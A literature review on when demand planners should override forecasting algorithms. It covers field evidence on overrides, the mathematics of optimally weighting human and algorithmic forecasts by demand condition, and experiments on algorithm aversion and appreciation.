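Product availability is another way to judge overrides, and the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 should have favoured planners. In *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) studied a distribution centre of a European online grocer, where purchasing managers could change the algorithm's safety stock. They compared 17 fresh products from the year to September 2019 with 28 food and household products from 2020. Actual orders stayed fairly close to the algorithm's recommendations in the first period, but in 2020 the managers ordered considerably more.

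Wang and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the managers had followed the algorithm. In the earlier period, the share of days without a stockout would have been about the same. In 2020, it would have been 10.6% higher, without a significant increase in average stock or waste. The managers had ordered more but still run out more often, presumably because much of the extra stock was for the wrong products or arrived on the wrong days.

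This result depends on a reconstruction, in which the researchers inferred the algorithm's rule from an interview and from its fit with past orders, and assumed that suppliers would have delivered the same share of a different order. The algorithm's task was also easier than forecasting a lockdown, because it reset the safety stock using the errors of the past 30 days and so adapted as errors grew. A rule like this one may still work tolerably well during a disruption that ruins a sales forecast.

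### Where overrides helped

At the European grocer, some overrides used information that the system could not have had, such as a local event or a competitor's action. According to KLU, these overrides have a more than 70% chance of improving the forecast, compared with 50% for all overrides. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, found similar potential at a British retailer, where planners could either change a forecast or add an event to the model that produced it. The planners could identify important special events, but they added events too often and inconsistently.

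New products are another promising case. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by Jen Choi and three co-authors, describes a car-parts retailer whose model recommends which of nearly half a million parts each store should stock. An average store has room for about 25,000. In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. The published percentages imply roughly this split of 100 decisions (the total is 101 because of rounding).

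| | Override needed | No override needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode the model | 10 | 38 |
| Manager followed the model | 10 | 43 |

Managers overrode half of the recommendations that needed changing (10 of 20) and nearly half of those that didn't (38 of 81), so overall they barely distinguished between the two. This resembles naive advice weighting, the habit of giving an algorithm roughly the same weight in every case.

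Choi and colleagues nevertheless found that overrides improved stocking decisions for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, where the model was weakest. Managers seemed to sense this only slightly without an explicit measure of the model's performance. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode the model on 48% of the older parts, they would override it on about 50% of the new ones. For parts with volatile demand, the odds were 5.7% higher, or one to two percentage points.

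*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a conflicting result for volatile demand. In its retail field experiment, human intervention added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty high. The results may differ because demand was uncertain for different reasons. Nobody can predict the random variation in next week's sales, so a planner who tries will only add error. But demand for a car part can also be volatile because more cars of a certain age are on the road, which a manager may know. Deciding whether to stock a part also means looking further ahead than forecasting a few days of sales. Volatility alone is therefore a poor signal that a planner should override the forecast.

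### Why planners override

Overrides that make forecasts worse can still contain useful information. Fildes and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that weighted the software's forecast and the planner's change according to what had worked best in the past, then applied it to later data. For the retailer's upward overrides, the mean error was 30.3% for the software, 47.7% for the planners and 27.4% for the reweighted forecast. The planners apparently knew something useful but greatly overstated its effect, although the model may also have corrected some of the software's own errors. For the manufacturers' downward overrides, reweighting only reduced the error from 29.8% to 28.6%, so those planners were already using their information almost as well as they could.

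The usual explanation for the overstatement is optimism, since planners may hope for high sales or believe too readily in a colleague's promotion. People with no stake in the sales, by contrast, tend to forecast too low for promotions. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion events* (Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, 2016), 112 management students forecast sales of twelve promoted products. The students knew that promotions raised sales by 50% on average and that the software's forecast left the promotion out. They also saw the result of one earlier promotion for each product and up to four comments, for example that a celebrity endorsement had fallen through.

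The students' median adjustment was only 30%. They seem to have chosen a number between the software's forecast and sales in the earlier promotion. The comments also moved their forecasts, even though the experimenters had assigned the comments at random. In a simpler version of the experiment with 30 executives, those who saw an earlier promotion but no comments made a median adjustment of 40%, which was not significantly below 50%.

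Rewarding some of the students when sales beat the average did not make them more optimistic. The prizes were only shopping vouchers, a different incentive from pleasing a sales director. Still, the experiment suggests that people don't automatically expect too much of a promotion, so some of the optimism in company data probably comes from the company itself.

Evidence from the retailer in the four-company study supports this. Its planners often confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock, and Fildes and colleagues think this confusion probably accounts for much of the upward bias. A planner who confuses the two looks optimistic in the records even if their private expectation was sound.

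Choi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on incentives, because the same managers made stocking decisions for two kinds of store. The retailer owned some of the stores, while others had independent owners who worried more about cash and saw the model's recommendations as a sales ploy. Managers were no more likely to override the model for independent stores, but 37% of their overrides for those stores removed stock, compared with 7% for company stores. These decisions were worse because the rejected parts would often have sold. So downward overrides do not always help, and here they did harm because they reflected the owners' preferences instead of information about demand.

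An override can also serve a goal that the algorithm ignores. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007), in *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets and found that managers consistently ordered earlier than the automated system advised. They argue that this may happen when managers' incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising cost, or when managers think the system is missing something. A manager might, for example, want a delivery to arrive on a quiet day, when staff have time to unpack it. An accuracy report would not, and perhaps should not, change that manager's mind.

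The wish for control is harder to measure. Fildes and Goodwin's evidence for it comes from interviews and watching meetings at the drug company. Its managers had picked the software by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use. The sales and marketing staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts. Overriding also let product managers show that they knew their markets and push the forecasts in a direction that suited them.

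In the meetings, managers looked for the cause of every recent movement in sales ("Why was October low and November high?") and often had to guess. People who believe that every movement has a cause will think an algorithm that ignores random variation has missed something. Special events made this worse, according to Fildes and Goodwin. When the software missed an event the managers had expected, they also lost faith in its forecasts for ordinary months, when its errors were unavoidable.

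Private information, incentives and a taste for control probably all influence overrides, and the field data rarely separate their effects. But planners also lacked basic facts about their algorithms. The software at the four companies gave no reliable measure of whether overrides had helped, and none of the companies reviewed why so many had gone in the wrong direction. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, only 44% of forecasters said they checked whether their interventions improved accuracy. At the European grocer, planners adjusted forecasts for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. They were right that a discount would raise sales, but didn't know that the forecast already included the increase.

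## Why should accuracy by demand condition help more than one overall figure?

A firm can give its planners one overall accuracy figure for their forecasting algorithm or a separate figure for each demand condition. Separate figures should help mainly because a planner who averages their own forecast with the algorithm's needs to know how accurate each is to choose the weights, and weights that suit ordinary weeks can be badly wrong during a promotion.

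### The best weight on the algorithm

In 1969, the economists Bates and Granger worked out the best way to average two forecasts (reviewed in *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022). *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, applies their method to a company with one sales forecast from a statistical model and another from its regional sales managers, which is close to a planner's situation.

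Suppose a planner starts from their own forecast and moves a fraction w of the way to the algorithm's, so that w is the weight on advice. If neither forecast is biased, the final one isn't either, and its error is w times the algorithm's error plus (1 − w) times the planner's. Let σa and σh be the standard deviations of the algorithm's and the planner's errors, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The mean squared error of the final forecast is then

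w²σa² + (1 − w)²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσaσh

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

2wσa² − 2(1 − w)σh² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσaσh = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight:

w = (σh² − ρσaσh) ÷ (σa² + σh² − 2ρσaσh)

When the errors are uncorrelated, this simplifies to σh² ÷ (σa² + σh²), so the algorithm should get more weight the less accurate the planner is. Two equally accurate forecasts each get half the weight, whatever the correlation. The best average is never worse than the better of the two forecasts, because w = 0 and w = 1 are among the options.

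The derivation assumes that σa and σh stay the same over time. When accuracy depends on the demand condition, they don't.

### Steady weeks and promotions

Suppose half of a planner's forecasts are for steady weeks and half are for promotions, and the planner's errors are uncorrelated with the algorithm's. The planner's errors have a standard deviation of 20 cases in both conditions. The algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 cases in steady weeks but 40 in promotions, because the planner has information about promotions that the algorithm lacks.

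| | σa | σh | Best weight | Squared error at best weight | Squared error at a weight of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady weeks | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 195 |
| Promotions | 40 | 20 | 0.2 | 320 | 349 |
| Average | | | | 200 | 272 |

The algorithm's mean squared error is (100 + 1,600) ÷ 2 = 850 and the planner's is 400, so the best single weight a planner can choose from overall figures is 400 ÷ 1,250 = 0.32. A planner who sees only these figures will correctly conclude that their own forecasts are better on average. Yet in half of all weeks, the algorithm's typical error is half the planner's. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, draw the same distinction between which forecast was more accurate on average and whether one can predict which will be more accurate next time.

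In this example, four-fifths of the gain from separate figures comes from learning to rely on the algorithm in steady weeks, and the rest comes from the warning about promotions. If only one forecast in ten were for a promotion, the algorithm would have the lower overall squared error (250 against 400), and the best single weight would be 0.62. Separate weights would then cut the squared error from 154 to 104, and about 70% of that gain would come from promotions. So the condition the planner most needs to hear about depends on how common each one is.

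An overall figure can correct a planner who follows the algorithm far too much or too little. But it can't help the planner choose when to follow it, and Guo and colleagues attribute that part of the loss to poor discrimination. Lee and See similarly suggest that people may need specific information about each part of an automated system before they can trust some parts more than others.

Separate figures matter even more to a planner who picks one of the two forecasts instead of averaging them. In the example, the best fixed policy for such a planner is to ignore the algorithm, which gives an error of 400. Following the algorithm only in steady weeks lowers the error to 250. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that a person who gives an algorithm a constant weight can never do better than both would alone. Their model assumes that the combined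 loss in each condition lies between the person's and the algorithm's. This is true of picking, but averaging can break this assumption because errors can cancel, as when one forecast is 10 too high and the other 10 too low. That is why averaging with a constant weight of 0.32 can give an error of 272 in the example, well below 400.

### When the errors overlap

Planners and algorithms often use the same sales history, and most planners see the algorithm's forecast before forming their own view, so the two tend to err in the same direction. Petropoulos and colleagues note that combining forecasts helps less when this happens.

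With ρ = 0.5 in both conditions, the best weight is (400 − 100) ÷ (100 + 400 − 200) = 1 in steady weeks and (400 − 400) ÷ (1,600 + 400 − 800) = 0 in promotions. The planner should simply pick the better forecast each time. The best single weight falls to 0.2. (That calculation uses the average of ρσaσh across the two conditions, which is 250 and implies an overall correlation of about 0.43.)

| What the planner does | Squared error, ρ = 0 | Squared error, ρ = 0.5 |
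|---|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 850 | 850 |
| Never follows it | 400 | 400 |
| Uses the best single weight | 272 | 370 |
| Picks the better forecast in each condition | 250 | 250 |
| Uses the best weight in each condition | 200 | 250 |

Correlation raises the error of both averaging policies, but it also raises the gain from separate weights from 72 to 120, because averaging does less to make up for a wrong weight when errors cancel less.

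*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a compatible result for people in general. Access to an AI system can't worsen the decisions of someone who combines the information perfectly, but any overlap with what the person already knows reduces the benefit. Planners are unlikely to know the correlation ρ, and may ignore it. In the example, a planner who ignores it and uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when ρ is really 0.5 has a squared error of 280, only 30 above the minimum and far below the 370 from the best single weight.

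Higher correlations lead to odd advice. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weight lies between 0 and 1 only if ρ is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 in both conditions here. With ρ = 0.8, the best weight on the algorithm in steady weeks would be 1.33. If the planner expected 130 cases and the algorithm forecast 100, the final forecast should then be 90, because a planner's forecast above the algorithm's suggests that both are too high. Few firms could estimate ρ well enough to act on this.

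Correlation also affects whether the planner should use the algorithm at all. The formula gives the algorithm a positive weight only if σh is greater than ρσa. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines people who don't know exactly how their errors relate to an AI system's and want to be sure that using it helps. The more positive the correlation could be, the better the AI and the worse the person must perform to justify relying on the AI.

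### What has to hold for disclosure to pay

Separate accuracy figures can help only if the planner's accuracy relative to the algorithm's differs between conditions. The planner must also be able to recognise the condition, know their own accuracy in it, and act on the difference. Changing the example, again with uncorrelated errors, shows how much each requirement matters.

Separate figures help only if the algorithm's accuracy changes relative to the planner's. Suppose the planner also gets worse in promotions, with a standard deviation of 80 instead of 20. The algorithm's errors are then half the size of the planner's in both conditions, so the best weight is 0.8 in both, and the overall figures also give 0.8. Separate figures add nothing, even though the algorithm's typical error is four times as large in promotions. But there can still be something to gain when both get worse by different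 amounts. Donahue and colleagues prove that a person and an algorithm together can beat either one alone when both do worse in the same condition, provided one gets worse by much more than the other.

A planner who can't tell the conditions apart will apply the weights to the wrong weeks. Giving the algorithm a weight of 0.2 in a steady week produces a squared error of 260, and giving it 0.8 in a promotion produces 1,040. If the planner mislabels a share q of the weeks in each condition, the average error is 200 + 450q, which exceeds the single-weight error of 272 once q is above 16%. A planner who knows that the labels are unreliable can use less extreme weights. If a quarter of the weeks are mislabelled, weights of 0.46 for weeks labelled steady and 0.25 for weeks labelled as promotions give an error of 259, slightly better than a single weight.

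Promotions are usually easy to recognise because they are in a calendar, but a sudden break in demand may take weeks to show. Economists have built methods for both cases. In *State-Varying Model Averaging Prediction*, Sun, Hong and Cai (2025) let the weights on different models depend on something the forecaster can observe, since the best forecast in an economic expansion may lose its value in a recession. In *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, Elliott and Timmermann (2005) infer a hidden state from the data, and their method did well for a variety of macroeconomic variables. A planner whose accuracy report doesn't label demand conditions would have to infer them by eye.

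The weakest assumption here is probably that planners know their own accuracy, since fewer than half of the forecasters in one survey checked whether their interventions helped. Simple overconfidence does limited damage. A planner who believes their standard deviation is 10 in both conditions when it is really 20 gives the algorithm too little weight in both, but separate figures still reduce the squared error from 330 to 242.

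Overconfidence limited to promotions is much more dangerous. Suppose the earlier planner, whose standard deviation in promotions is 80, believes it is 20. If they see only the algorithm's overall figure, they give the algorithm a weight of 0.32, and the error is about 1,660. If they learn that it does badly in promotions, they cut its weight there to 0.2 and raise it to 0.8 in steady weeks. The error then rises to 2,120, even though the disclosure was accurate. A firm can avoid this by reporting the planner's accuracy next to the algorithm's, but it must first record the planner's own forecasts.

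The planner also has to use the information. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend towards naive advice weighting, and a planner who does this can't get squared error below 272 however good the report is. Experiments would need to test whether people vary their weights when they learn where an algorithm fails. Even a planner who moves only halfway from 0.32 to the best weights, using 0.56 and 0.26, gets three-quarters of the gain, because squared error is fairly flat near its minimum.

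Relying on an algorithm more in the wrong cases increases losses. Donahue and colleagues give an invented example in which a doctor and an algorithm grade two equally common kinds of patient. The doctor's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. In every version of the example, the doctor gives the algorithm an average weight of one half. If the doctor relies on it mostly for the kind of patient it grades worse than they do, the combined loss is 0.79, higher than either alone. Relying on it mostly for the other kind reduces the loss to 0.53. The loss falls below the algorithm's own, to 0.45, only when the differences between the two kinds of patient are larger.

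Erratic weights also reduce the gain. Claeskens and colleagues show that when weights vary independently of the forecasts, the squared error rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. That gap has a variance of 500 in steady weeks and 2,000 in promotions, so the same variation in the weights adds four times as much squared error in promotions.

Firms have to estimate accuracy from past data, and errors in those estimates reduce the gain from weighting. Suppose a firm estimates both σa and σh from ten past promotions, and forecast errors follow a bell curve. Uncertainty in the resulting weight then adds roughly 24 to the squared error in promotions, where the ideal weight would have reduced it by only 29. With ten steady weeks, the uncertainty adds about 6, while the ideal weight would have reduced the squared error by 115. Such estimation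 error helps explain why simple averages so often beat sophisticated weights, a pattern that Wang, Hyndman and colleagues document over decades of research. It is also a reason to separate only a few conditions, each with plenty of data.

### A known bias needs a correction

All of this assumes that neither forecast is biased, but an algorithm that has no information about promotions will usually underestimate demand during them. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists checking each forecast for bias and correcting it as the first step in Bates and Granger's procedure, before weighting the forecasts.

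Giving the algorithm less weight can't replace correcting its bias. Suppose its typical error of 40 cases in promotions comes from a forecast that is 32 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 24 (32² + 24² = 40²). A planner who knows only the figure of 40 will still use a weight of 0.2 and get a squared error of 320, and the final forecast will be 6.4 cases too low on average. If the planner knows about the bias, they can add 32 to the algorithm's forecast first. The corrected forecast has a standard deviation of 24, so its best weight rises to 0.41 and the squared error falls to 236. If both forecasts were 10 cases too low, any weighted average of them would also be 10 too low.

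Statisticians can estimate the correction and the weights together by adding a constant to the combination. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) attributes this method to Granger and Ramanathan and explains that the constant makes the errors average zero over the past data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows that even a combined forecast can benefit from a further correction. The same seems true of forecasts that planners have adjusted. In *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, a considerable part of the error in final forecasts was systematic and predictable, and correcting for it substantially improved accuracy.

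## Does an overall accuracy figure, or the sight of errors, change reliance?

People respond to an overall accuracy figure, but they use it much better when they also know how accurate they are themselves. Watching an algorithm make errors has less consistent effects. In some experiments people abandoned a good algorithm after seeing it err, while in others a few good forecasts led them to follow a bad one. Nearly all the participants were students or online workers, and few of them forecast product demand.

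### Almost the same weight for a good and a bad algorithm

Being told that an algorithm's error is 18% means little to someone who doesn't know their own error. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) tested what people do with such a figure. In an online experiment, 288 students at Osaka University saw graphs that each showed twelve months of share prices for an unnamed large American company, and they forecast the price 30 days after the graph ended. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and submitted a final one. For ten of the graphs they had to choose either their own forecast or the algorithm's, and for another ten they could enter any number. They earned more if their final forecast was more accurate on one graph picked at random.

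The researchers told about half the students that the algorithm's mean absolute percentage error was around 4.9%, and told the others it was 18.4%. Students who did a practice round had an average error of about 8%, so one algorithm was better than a typical student and the other was much worse. Students who had no practice round could not know this. When students were free to enter any number, they gave the good algorithm a weight of 0.515 and the bad one 0.469, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure had some effect when they had to choose, as they took the good algorithm's forecast 62% of the time and the bad one's 48% of the time.

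Tse and colleagues also asked the students to compare their own accuracy with the algorithm's. Students without practice rated themselves slightly less accurate than the algorithm, whichever algorithm they had. They apparently considered an error of 18.4% normal for a hard task.

The other students practised on ten graphs. Some then saw only their own errors, and others also saw the algorithm's errors on the same graphs. The table gives the average weight placed on the algorithm. In the forced-choice columns, this is the share of forecasts taken from it.

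| What the students knew | Good algorithm, any number | Bad algorithm, any number | Good algorithm, forced choice | Bad algorithm, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's overall error | 0.515 | 0.469 | 0.624 | 0.476 |
| That figure and their own practice errors | 0.435 | 0.171 | 0.481 | 0.198 |
| That figure and both sets of practice errors | 0.482 | 0.168 | 0.552 | 0.277 |

When students could adjust freely, knowing their own errors widened the gap in reliance between the two algorithms from about 0.05 to 0.26. The gap widened entirely because they relied less on the bad algorithm. They also relied less on the good one, significantly so in the forced choice, even though they had just learned that it was more accurate than they were. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. But they also suggest that students without practice had expected their own errors to be larger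 than 8%, in which case the practice round would have raised students' opinion of their own accuracy. Students who did badly in practice relied more on the good algorithm, which fits the second explanation.

Seeing the algorithm's errors on practice graphs changed students' reliance little. On the ten practice graphs, the two algorithms happened to have errors of 5.9% and 10.1%, which made them look more alike than the stated figures did. In the forced choice, students who saw this record followed the bad algorithm somewhat more than students who were given only its stated error of 18.4%. This was reasonable, because the errors they saw were smaller.

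Even a weight of 0.17 on the bad algorithm was too high, since it made the students' final forecasts less accurate than their initial ones. This is surprising because the best weight would be about 0.16 if the students' errors (8.1%) and the algorithm's (18.4%) were uncorrelated, treating these averages as standard deviations. The errors were likely correlated, because when a share price jumps unexpectedly, both forecasts miss in the same direction. Once the correlation exceeds 8.1 ÷ 18.4, or 0.44, the best weight on the algorithm is zero. So someone who knows both accuracy figures can still rely too much on a weak algorithm.

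Unlike these students, who didn't even know the companies' names, planners know their products and often have private information. But planners whose firms keep no record of initial forecasts may be closer to the students who had no practice than you'd expect from their years of experience.

### Does the source of the advice matter?

The Osaka experiment compared a good algorithm with a bad one. Many other experiments compare an algorithm with a person who gives the same advice. In Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), *Algorithm appreciation*, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. They estimated something from a picture, or forecast the popularity of songs or romantic attraction. Algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among experienced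 professionals who forecast regularly, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how much planners would rely on an algorithm.

An accuracy figure doesn't seem to remove this preference. Across five experiments in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022), people mostly followed algorithmic advice more than identical human advice, because they trusted the algorithm more. A summary of the algorithm's prediction errors did not reduce the preference, but a more detailed format did. The paper's explanation is that the details probably took more mental effort to process. The preference was also weaker among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. If this explanation is right, a firm that sends planners pages of past errors could reduce their reliance on the algorithm for a reason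 unrelated to its quality.

However, these results provide little evidence about calibration. They measure the gap between people's use of algorithmic and human advice of the same quality, which can stay constant even when people rely far too much or too little on both. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* is more relevant because it examines how use varies with accuracy. It compares advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with a person's judgment. Explicit accuracy information increased the use of advice from all three sources, and people used the more accurate sources more. The second result is encouraging because a firm wants disclosure to reduce reliance on an algorithm that performs badly, which a general rise in advice-taking would not do.

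Participants in that study also expected human-in-the-loop systems to be the most accurate source, but did not use their advice more. Production or finance staff receive this kind of advice when a planner has reviewed the demand forecast they are given. They too may need evidence, such as forecast value added, that the review improved the forecast.

### A stated figure and a short track record

A planner who is told that an algorithm is 90% accurate will soon see how it performs in practice, which may not match that figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied this with paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read about participants in real speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it.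 Each prediction was yes or no, so workers could not blend theirs with the model's, as a planner can.

In the first experiment, 1,994 workers made 40 predictions each. The researchers told some that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on other data, and gave the rest no figure. They all saw the same model predictions, so only the stated figure could explain differences between the groups. Halfway through, the workers learned their own score on the first 20 predictions and the model's, which was always 80%.

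Yin and colleagues measured how often workers switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. Before the feedback, workers switched more often if they had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between workers in how often they switched before the feedback, and only 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

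In a second experiment, with 757 workers, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. Workers who saw the perfect score still followed a model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than one with 60%, but there was no detectable difference among those who saw the score of 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, used stated accuracies that were further apart (50% and 90%) and found that they still affected reliance after a low score. The observed score affected reliance whichever figure the workers had been given.

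Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 online workers and added a third piece of information, the model's confidence in each prediction. The table shows how much each kind of information changed the workers' responses after seeing the first 20 results. The effects are in standard deviations, which express each change relative to the usual differences between people.

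| Comparison | How often workers switched to the model | How likely they thought its predictions were to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| High confidence instead of low | No reliable effect | 0.56 |

The confidence scores changed the beliefs workers reported but had no reliable effect on their actions. This doesn't prove that people ignore confidence, because each worker saw either only high scores (0.8 to 1) or only low ones (0.5 to 0.8). Nobody had to choose between following a confident prediction and a doubtful one, which would be closer to a planner's decision when the algorithm performs better in some demand conditions than in others.

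Rechkemmer and Yin warn that relying so heavily on 20 results may be irrational, but that depends on how far the results are from the stated figure. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or lower on 20 predictions about 13% of the time, so such a score is weak evidence against the stated figure. It will score 55% or lower less than once in 10,000 times, so workers who saw 55% had good reason to doubt a stated accuracy of 90%, at least for these daters. Likewise, a couple of bad months should hardly change planners' view of an accuracy figure based on several years, but a long run of large errors probably means that conditions have changed.

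The workers do not seem to have judged the model mainly by whether it lived up to its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, they agreed with it more often after the feedback, even when they had expected 95% accuracy and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the workers compared the model's score with their own. Only 3.4% of the workers had done as well as the model. There was one exception. Among workers who had been told 90% and then saw 55%, those who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow the model significantly more afterwards.

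This comparison with one's own score helps explain why feedback reduced reliance in Osaka but increased it here. The students had probably underestimated themselves, so their results made them more confident. The online workers learned that they were worse than the model. In Rechkemmer and Yin's version of the task, workers got only 54% of their first 20 initial predictions right. Telling planners about their own accuracy could therefore lower or raise their reliance, depending on whether they had underestimated or overestimated themselves. Yin and colleagues recommend that people make some predictions themselves before they use a model, to find out how good they are.

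### When seeing errors puts people off

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, which Tse and colleagues summarise, participants predicted students' performance or ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had seen the algorithm's results relied on it less, even when they had seen it outperform humans. They received feedback on individual forecasts but no overall accuracy figure. In one of the experiments, a control group who had not seen the results relied on the algorithm more than on another person. People can therefore show either appreciation or aversion in the same task, depending on what they have seen.

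A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. They accept a colleague's mistake as human but take a machine's error as a sign of a fault that will recur. Daschner and Obermaier (2022), in *Algorithm aversion?*, point out that this expectation suits some tasks better than others. An alarm that reports a fire is right or wrong, and the operator can often check. They cite Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) for the point that a forecast always contains some random error. Planners who judge each forecast as simply right or wrong will therefore be disappointed almost every week.

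The size of the error may matter too. Tse and colleagues describe an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017) in which participants forecast the number of orthopaedic operations, a kind of demand forecast. On average, participants used advice from an algorithm and an expert about equally, but after severe errors they reduced their use of the algorithm's advice more than the expert's.

The task may also affect whether feedback causes aversion. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, distinguish between forecasts made from cues, such as a student's grades and test scores, and forecasts that extend a series of past values. With cues, people preferred algorithmic forecasts when they had no feedback on outcomes, and human ones when they did. Studies of time series have found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suggest that the difference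 may come from how researchers measured preference. Either way, demand planners mostly work with time series, so the classic evidence for aversion may not apply to them.

### Good and bad advice about product demand

In *Algorithm aversion?*, 389 people at a German university forecast the next week's demand for a product from a chart of the past 14 weeks. Their median age was 22, so most were probably students. They practised twice and saw their errors, so they had some idea of their own accuracy. Each then forecast demand in one country, saw advice from "an algorithm" or "a colleague", and could adjust the forecast to any number. After seeing how far off they and the advisor had been, they did the same for a second country.

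The advice was the same whatever its supposed source, but it had one of three levels of accuracy. Participants' own initial errors in the first country averaged about 11%. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice in the first country, and in the second country after feedback.

| Error of the advice | Weight on the algorithm, first and second country | Weight on the colleague, first and second country |
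|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.39 |
| 10.7% | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| 15.1% | 0.45, 0.28 | 0.42, 0.28 |

Participants reduced the weight on advice that was worse than their own forecast, whether it came from the colleague or the algorithm. When the advice was about as accurate as their own forecast, they gave the colleague much less weight (0.28) but hardly changed their reliance on the algorithm (0.41). This is the opposite of algorithm aversion. Their response to the algorithm was also better, because the best weight in that case is one half.

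Bad advice put participants off the algorithm more than good advice persuaded them to rely on it. If the errors of 5.4% and 11% were typical and uncorrelated, the best weight on the good advice would be about 0.8, but participants gave the algorithm a weight of only 0.42 after the feedback. Some caution was reasonable because a single result is weak evidence, but a single bad result, which is equally weak evidence, reduced the weight on the algorithm by more than a third.

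Trust ratings changed differently from reliance. When the algorithm's advice was about as accurate as the participants' own forecasts, their ratings of its competence, helpfulness and reliability fell from 5.1 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but the weight they gave it stayed the same. Before the feedback, these ratings didn't predict how much weight participants gave the algorithm. A firm that only surveyed its planners could wrongly conclude that they had stopped using an algorithm.

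Longer experience can create a different problem. *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Daschner, 2024) reports an experiment with Obermaier in which 205 participants, again at a German university, forecast demand for a new product in nine countries. After each forecast, about half saw their own error and the advisor's, and the others got no feedback. The advice was better than the typical participant's own forecast in every country except the second and seventh. In the second, it missed by 14%, compared with a median of 6.5% for the participants. In the seventh, the researchers altered it so that it missed by 50%, compared with 7% for the participants.

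Participants with feedback gave these two bad forecasts 0.155 more weight, on average, than those without. If a participant's own forecast is 7% too high and the advice is 50% too high, this extra weight adds about 6.7 percentage points to the error. The algorithm's record by then justified some trust, but the feedback could not show that the next forecast would be bad. Participants without feedback had only the chart and their own forecast to judge the advice by, and seem to have been more sceptical when it looked implausible.

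Feedback on a bad forecast reduced reliance, but only on the next forecast, when the advice was good again. Reliance recovered after one more good result. Daschner found no general preference for the algorithm over the colleague in this experiment, and only weak evidence that people gave the algorithm's bad advice more weight than the colleague's. People did not reduce their reliance significantly more after the algorithm's errors than after the colleague's.

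The published version, Daschner and Obermaier's *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, reports the same main result, that feedback increased the use of advice, including bad advice. In a second experiment, participants saw a range of likely demand instead of a single number. This may have helped them use bad advice less, but the benefit weakened as the ranges became less informative.

### Why the experiments disagree

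The experiments differ in what participants knew about themselves, whether they could blend the forecasts, and whether they saw a summary or individual errors. The table compares the experiments reported in enough detail to check all three.

| Task and participants | Knew their own accuracy? | Possible final answers | Evidence about the algorithm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, students without practice | No | Any number | Overall error | Almost equal weight on the good and bad algorithm |
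| Share prices, students without practice | No | One of the two forecasts | Overall error | Somewhat more reliance on the good algorithm |
| Share prices, students after practice | Yes | Any number | Overall error, sometimes with individual errors | Much less weight on the bad algorithm |
| Speed dating, online workers | Yes, after 20 predictions | Yes or no | Stated accuracy, then a score over 20 predictions | Usually more reliance if the model beat them |
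| Product demand in two countries, university participants | Roughly, from two practice rounds | Any number | One individual error | Less weight on the algorithm only if it was worse than they were |
| Product demand in nine countries, university participants | Yes, if they received feedback | Any number | Individual errors after each forecast | More weight on the algorithm, including on its bad forecasts |

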